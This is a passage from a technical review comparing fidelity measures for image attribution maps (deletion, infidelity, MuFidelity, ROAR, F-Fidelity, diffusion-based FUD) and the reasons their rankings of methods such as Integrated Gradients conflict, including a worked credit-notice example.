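That comparison might not show which method is better, because the three measures could give conflicting results, as the fidelity measures did for the PixelDiT paths. Researchers who score the same maps with many measures often find such conflicts.

### The same maps under many measures

Tomsett et al. (2020) applied reliability tests from psychometrics, the science of psychological testing, to measures of fidelity. Shanklin and colleagues report that the measures did not capture a single notion of fidelity. Gevaert and colleagues add that the scores depended heavily on whether removed pixels were set to zero or replaced with random noise, and on whether removal began with the most or the least important pixels.

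Gevaert and colleagues widened the comparison to fourteen measures and eight image collections, from handwritten digits to ImageNet, with 256 correctly classified pictures from each. For each attribution method, they checked whether the pictures that scored well on one measure also scored well on another, and most of the correlations were low. On large photographs, methods with coarse maps, such as Grad-CAM, tended to do best on a test of whether the map finds a patch added to fool the network, while methods with finer maps tended to do better on deletion. A measure's ranking of the methods also often changed from one picture to the next. The fourteen measures included Sensitivity-n, which uses the same correlation as MuFidelity, but did not include a monotonicity measure.

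*An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods* covers both. The experiment used 2,000 photographs from ImageNet and 2,000 from CIFAR-10 to score nine attribution methods, including IG, and three controls that don't depend on the network: random values, an edge detector and a bright spot in the centre. The experimenters averaged each method's scores and compared the resulting rankings by Kendall's $\tau$, the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. The nine methods and three controls form 66 pairs, so a $\tau$ of 0.2 means that two rankings order about 26 pairs differently.

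They ran six fidelity measures on ResNet-50 with four replacement values for the removed pixels: black, white and two kinds of random value. Only a version of deletion that removes square patches kept $\tau$ above 0.85 throughout. For every other measure, including MuFidelity and Spearman monotonicity, changing the replacement value reversed at least three pairs. For pixel-by-pixel deletion and the monotonicity test of Arya and colleagues, $\tau$ sometimes fell below 0.2. The $\tau$ between these two measures was $-0.67$ when removed pixels turned white and $-0.01$ when they took a random value from the picture's own range.

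MuFidelity agreed fairly well with the faithfulness estimate, a closely related correlation, on ImageNet when black was the replacement ($\tau$ was 0.82 on ResNet-50 and 0.73 on VGG-16). But no two fidelity measures agreed significantly on every network and dataset. The test of Arya and colleagues almost always returned "false", although it returned "true" every time in the Quantus tutorial. The experimenters therefore replaced the true-or-false result with the degree to which the probability kept rising.

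Gevaert and colleagues reached a milder conclusion about replacement values. On ImageNet, they replaced pixels with the average colour, a blurred copy of the image or random noise, and scores from the same measure correlated at between 0.54 and 0.92. They consider the three versions largely redundant. But they computed these correlations across images, not across attribution methods. An image that the network classifies confidently may get a high insertion score with any replacement, so the correlation can be high even if the ranking of the methods changes.

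### Why the verdicts differ

A linear model shows how a replacement value can reverse a ranking. Let $F(x_1,x_2) = x_1 - 2x_2$, with the input at $(0.9,\,0.3)$.

| Change | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| First pixel painted black | falls by 0.9 |
| Second pixel painted black | rises by 0.6 |
| First pixel painted white | rises by 0.1 |
| Second pixel painted white | falls by 1.4 |

A deletion test that replaces pixels with black gives a better score to a map that ranks the first pixel higher, while one that replaces them with white gives a better score to a map that ranks the second pixel higher. IG returns $(0.9,\,-0.6)$ from a black baseline and $(-0.1,\,1.4)$ from a white one, so each test gives the better score to the IG map whose baseline matches its replacement colour.

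With a real network, removing pixels also creates pictures unlike the training data. *F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2025) measured this effect on a ResNet trained on CIFAR-100. The network's accuracy fell from 73% to 57% with 5% of the input masked, and to 42% with 10% masked. After further training on randomly masked pictures, its accuracy stayed at 73% at both masking levels. Most of the loss therefore came from the unfamiliar look of the masked pictures, not from missing information. A deletion test on the original network cannot separate these two causes.

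Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness Under the Distribution*, used a detector of unusual inputs to show how strange such pictures are. For ResNet-50, the detector rated a random altered picture as stranger than a random ordinary photograph 90% of the time for insertion and deletion tests and 78% of the time for the infidelity score. Guessing would give 50%. Zhu and colleagues also point out that painting over a black cat in black may strengthen the evidence for "black cat".

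Another cause is that the infidelity score, unlike MuFidelity and its relatives, depends on a map's scale. Among eleven methods that Zhu and colleagues tested, the plain gradient ranked first on Sensitivity-n and last on the infidelity score. Six other methods had infidelity scores between 0.0196 and 0.0201, far better than IG's 0.129. Tiny attributions in all six would explain such similar scores. A blank map predicts no change, so its infidelity score is the average squared drop, and a nearly blank map scores almost the same. If that is the reason, IG scored worse than these methods much as it scored worse than the constant maps described in the first section.

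Choosing the subsets at random also adds error. Gevaert and colleagues computed Sensitivity-n 100 times for each of 256 pictures, drawing 100 new subsets each time. On large photographs, the scores varied much more between repeats when the subsets were sets of individual pixels than when they were whole segments of the picture. Removing segments also made the ranking of methods more consistent from picture to picture. However, the segment version tests a weaker claim, because a map can be right about segments and wrong about the pixels inside them.

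Finally, when pixels interact, there is no single correct way to divide the attribution among them. Cai, Ardoin and colleagues give the example $F(x_1,x_2) = (x_1-x_2)^2$, with baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1,1)$, in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*. The gradient is zero along the straight path between these points, so IG returns $(0,0)$. Removing either input alone raises the output from 0 to 1, which makes this map look wrong, but removing both leaves the output at 0, which agrees with the map.

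### Retraining after removal

Hooker et al. (2019) tried to solve the problem of unfamiliar pictures with ROAR, short for "remove and retrain":

1. Compute an attribution map for every picture in the dataset, including the training pictures.
2. Replace the highest-ranked pixels in each picture with a fixed value.
3. Train the network again on the altered pictures.
4. Measure the new network's accuracy. The lower it is, the better the ranking of pixels.

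The new network was trained on altered pictures, so they are no longer unlike its training data. Surprisingly, many popular methods did no better than a random ranking. Cai and colleagues reproduced this with plain gradients, SmoothGrad and IG on three small datasets. With 90% of the pixels removed, all three methods did worse than random.

They trace these results to an implicit assumption. Let $N$ be the set of all pixels, $S$ the removed ones and $y$ the label. ROAR expects that

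$$\tilde I(N\setminus S;\,y)\approx 0,$$

where $\tilde I$ is the information about the label in the altered pictures. In other words, a good explanation should find every pixel that could help with the task. But an attribution map describes only what one network uses. If two pixels are always equal, as in an earlier example, and the network uses only the first, a retrained network can do just as well with the second.

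Cai and colleagues particularly emphasize negative attributions, which they call the "Sign issue". ROAR removes pixels from the highest attribution downwards, so pixels with large negative values stay in the image. These pixels may lie on the object itself. Suppose a network chooses between two classes and one pixel raises their logits from $(1,-1)$ to $(2,1)$. The pixel supports both classes, but the second more strongly, so the probability of the first class falls from 0.88 to 0.73. An attribution map for that probability can then give the pixel a negative value. ROAR leaves the pixel in place, and the retrained network can learn from it.

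They propose ranking pixels by the absolute value of their attributions before removing them. They also propose a second test that keeps the highest-ranked pixels and removes the rest, so that higher accuracy is better. To save time, they retrain only the network's last layer, on a tenth of the data. The table gives the area between the two tests' accuracy curves, and larger values are better. "Smoothed IG" averages IG over noisy copies, and a dash means the method was not part of the test.

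| Dataset and network | Plain gradient | SmoothGrad | IG | Expected Gradients | Smoothed IG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small network | 26.0 | 39.5 | 72.5 | – | – |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | $-1.4$ | 5.2 | 20.0 | – | – |
| STL-10, EfficientNet | $-0.4$ | 0.9 | 21.7 | – | – |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 2.8 | 9.6 | 21.5 | 20.7 | 30.1 |
| ImageNet, Swin-T | $-5.0$ | 14.4 | 3.3 | 15.6 | 30.1 |

IG does worse than random under ROAR but ranks first on the three small datasets. On the transformer Swin-T, though, it is barely better than random. Cai and colleagues suggest two possible reasons: a long flat stretch on the path, and cancellation between interacting pixels, as in $(x_1-x_2)^2$. They do not test which is responsible.

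IG's success on the small datasets is weaker evidence than it looks. Cai and colleagues replace removed pixels with IG's own baseline value, which gives IG an advantage over methods without a baseline. If that value is black, IG gives no credit to the black background of a handwritten digit. Once the kept pixels cover the strokes, painting the rest black reproduces the original digit. Cai and colleagues also cite IG's first place, which they expected on theoretical grounds, as support for their test, but this is a poor argument because the test is meant to find out whether IG deserves to come first.

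Two older objections concern retraining itself. Gevaert and colleagues left ROAR out of their comparison because a retrained network can use other parts of the picture, so its accuracy is more a measure of the data than of the original network. Retraining only the last layer reduces this problem. The second objection is that the shape of the removed area can reveal the class. If the removed pixels always form a bird shape in pictures of birds, the new network can recognise the silhouette. The same can happen when the top pixels are kept instead, because the shape of the kept region can also reveal the class.

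### Fine-tuning with random masks

Zheng and colleagues avoid the silhouette problem with a method called F-Fidelity. They first fine-tune a copy of the network on images with up to a tenth of the input masked at random, independently of any explanation. To test a map, they remove a random part of its highest-ranked pixels, never more than a tenth of the input, and record the copy's fall in accuracy. The copy was trained on masks of this size, and the same copy is used for every attribution method.

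To check the measure, they needed maps whose correct order they knew. They took the maps of one method and replaced growing shares of them with noise, from 0% to 100%. A reliable measure should rank the noisier maps lower. The table gives the rank correlation with the correct order when the highest-ranked pixels go first. (Its signs are reversed from the original, so that 1 is perfect.)

| Maps and dataset | Ordinary removal | ROAR | Random removal without fine-tuning | F-Fidelity |
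|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad-Squared, CIFAR-100 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Grad-CAM, CIFAR-100 | $-0.81$ | $-0.99$ | $-0.20$ | 0.60 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared, Tiny ImageNet | 0.69 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Grad-CAM, Tiny ImageNet | 0.97 | $-0.63$ | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With Grad-CAM on CIFAR-100, ordinary removal and ROAR ranked the maps in nearly the reverse of the correct order, probably because Grad-CAM marks a compact region, while noise scatters the removed pixels over the whole picture and so does more damage. Fine-tuning made a difference in only one of the four cases, since random removal gave the correct order in the other three without it. When the lowest-ranked pixels were removed first, all four measures gave the correct order.

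Distinguishing a map from noisy copies of itself is easier than ranking two different methods. The main image experiments use only SmoothGrad-Squared (a variant of SmoothGrad that squares the gradients) and Grad-CAM, so they do not show whether F-Fidelity would raise or lower IG's rank relative to its variants. Zheng and colleagues used IG for time series and text, but again compared it only with noisy copies of itself. The fine-tuned copy also differs slightly from the network that the map explains. For a vision transformer on CIFAR-100, fine-tuning lowered accuracy on intact pictures from 50% to 47%.

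### Filling the gaps with a diffusion model

Zhu and colleagues make the altered pictures more realistic without changing the network. Their measure, FUD, keeps the highest-ranked pixels and replaces the rest with noise. A diffusion model then turns the noise into plausible image content, while the program resets the kept pixels to their original values after every step. Near the end, when the picture already looks fairly natural, each step also moves the new content away from the class being explained, which is meant to stop the diffusion model from adding new evidence for that class. A map scores well if the network's confidence remains high as more low-ranked pixels are replaced.

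The infilled pictures were harder to detect than those from ordinary tests, but could still be distinguished from photographs. For ResNet-50, the detector rated them as stranger than photographs 69% of the time. IG's curve also became smoother. Its score for how steadily confidence falls, where 1 means a fall at every step, rose from 0.22 in the ordinary deletion test to 0.69 with FUD.

The ranks below are based on the scores that Zhu and colleagues report for eleven methods. Boundary-based IG uses a straight path from an image altered to fool the network. ISA, a newer method, also uses such images.

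| Method | Insertion | Deletion | Sensitivity-n | Infidelity score | FUD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 7 | 2 | 2 | 8 | 3 |
| Guided IG | 8 | 1 | 3 | 7 | 4 |
| Boundary-based IG | 5 | 9 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Expected Gradients | 9 | 8 | 10 | 9 | 8 |
| Plain gradient | 10 | 6 | 1 | 11 | 5 |
| ISA | 1 | 10 | 6 | 1 | 10 |

ISA ranks first among the eleven methods on insertion and the infidelity score, but second to last on deletion and FUD. IG ranks seventh on insertion but third on FUD, just ahead of Guided IG (0.313 against 0.310).

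FUD may favour IG for a reason unrelated to fidelity. IG's speckled maps keep pixels from all over the picture, and a diffusion model can often reconstruct what lies between them. When Zhu and colleagues removed half the pixels in IG's order, the infilled pictures had an average SSIM of 0.948 with the originals. The removed half was almost completely restored, so the network's confidence is weak evidence of whether IG kept the right half. A compact map leaves large gaps that are harder to fill. One could check this explanation by scoring a random map, which also scatters its top pixels.

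A second concern is that the push away from the class uses the gradients of the network under test. A small change along those gradients can lower a network's confidence without changing what a person sees. Zhu and colleagues cite this danger as one reason for not testing pictures that keep only the unimportant pixels. FUD is also slow, taking about four seconds per picture and map with the recommended 100 steps.

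The remedies also give conflicting results. Expected Gradients does far better than the plain gradient on both networks in Cai and colleagues' ImageNet tests, but slightly worse under FUD (0.275 against 0.283).

### Two explanations in opposite orders

Better pictures and more subsets would not remove every contradiction. Shanklin and colleagues prove this with a function of four inputs, each either present or absent. The score is 20 with all four present, and removing them one at a time lowers it by 12, 3, 2 and 1. Some of the pairs, left on their own, give these scores:

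| Inputs present | Score |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1 |
| 1 and 4 | 5 |
| 2 and 3 | 7 |
| 3 and 4 | 6 |

They compare three maps on infidelity, with one input removed at a time, and on two measures that consider only a map's top two inputs. Sufficiency is the drop in the model's score when only those two inputs remain (lower is better), and comprehensiveness is the drop when those two are removed (higher is better). The last two columns extend their example to MuFidelity with single inputs and to Spearman monotonicity.

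| Map | Infidelity score | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness | MuFidelity | Spearman monotonicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(12,3,2,1)$ | 0 | 19 | 14 | 1 | 1 |
| $(2,4,3,1)$ | 25.5 | 13 | 15 | $-0.10$ | 0.4 |
| $(2,1,4,3)$ | 28 | 14 | 19 | $-0.36$ | $-0.6$ |

The first map exactly predicts the effect of removing any one input, but it is the worst of the three on sufficiency and comprehensiveness. Input 1 contributes a great deal when the other three inputs are present and little without them. The second map is best on sufficiency and the third on comprehensiveness. There is no measurement error in these results, and the function never decreases when an input is added.

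Shanklin and colleagues conclude that "faithful" is an incomplete description. A faithful explanation makes an accurate claim about the model, but a list of attributions does not specify the claim. It could mean that removing the inputs would lower the score by the listed amounts, that the top inputs are enough to produce the score, or that the score depends on them. A measure specifies which altered inputs to consider, what response would confirm the explanation, and how to combine the results. Whoever chooses the measure should therefore justify these choices by what the explanation is for.

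Their case study comes from lending. United States law requires a lender that refuses credit to state its principal reasons, and researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed using Shapley values to choose them. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit raise an applicant's risk score by 4, but only in combination, while missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley values of credit history and credit use are 2 each, so a notice with two reasons would list missed payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either credit history or credit use would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either factor on the notice, and the notice would give an applicant whose credit use had been misreported no reason to check it.

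Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one can also be wrong. If a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad, and both are, correcting only one changes nothing, so neither would appear on the notice. Shanklin and colleagues find that the purpose of the notice supports comparing the applicant with someone who was only just approved, but does not determine how to treat interactions.

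The same reasoning applies to images. An auditor who suspects that a network relies on the letters in the corner of an X-ray needs a test of comprehensiveness, which measures how the output changes when the letters are removed. A doctor who asks whether the highlighted lesion is enough to explain a grade needs a test of sufficiency. The best map for one purpose may do badly on the test for the other.

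Others think some of the measures are simply bad. Shanklin and colleagues quote the conclusion of Miró-Nicolau et al. (2025) that some "are not reliable enough to be used in real scenarios". The controls in *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods* support this view. No fidelity measure consistently ranked all three controls low. The bright central spot ranked first or last on the test of Arya and colleagues, depending on the dataset. This result is not conclusive, because the object is often in the middle of a photograph and the spot may cover pixels the network uses. That explanation does not apply to a random map, which both versions of deletion ranked well on ResNet-50.

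The two views concern different questions. Shanklin and colleagues explain why exact measures can disagree, and they treat errors in estimating a chosen quantity as a separate problem. Sampling error in MuFidelity is an estimation error, and using more subsets would reduce it. But a deletion score that rewards random maps is a poor basis for choosing between IG and its variants, whatever purpose the explanation serves.
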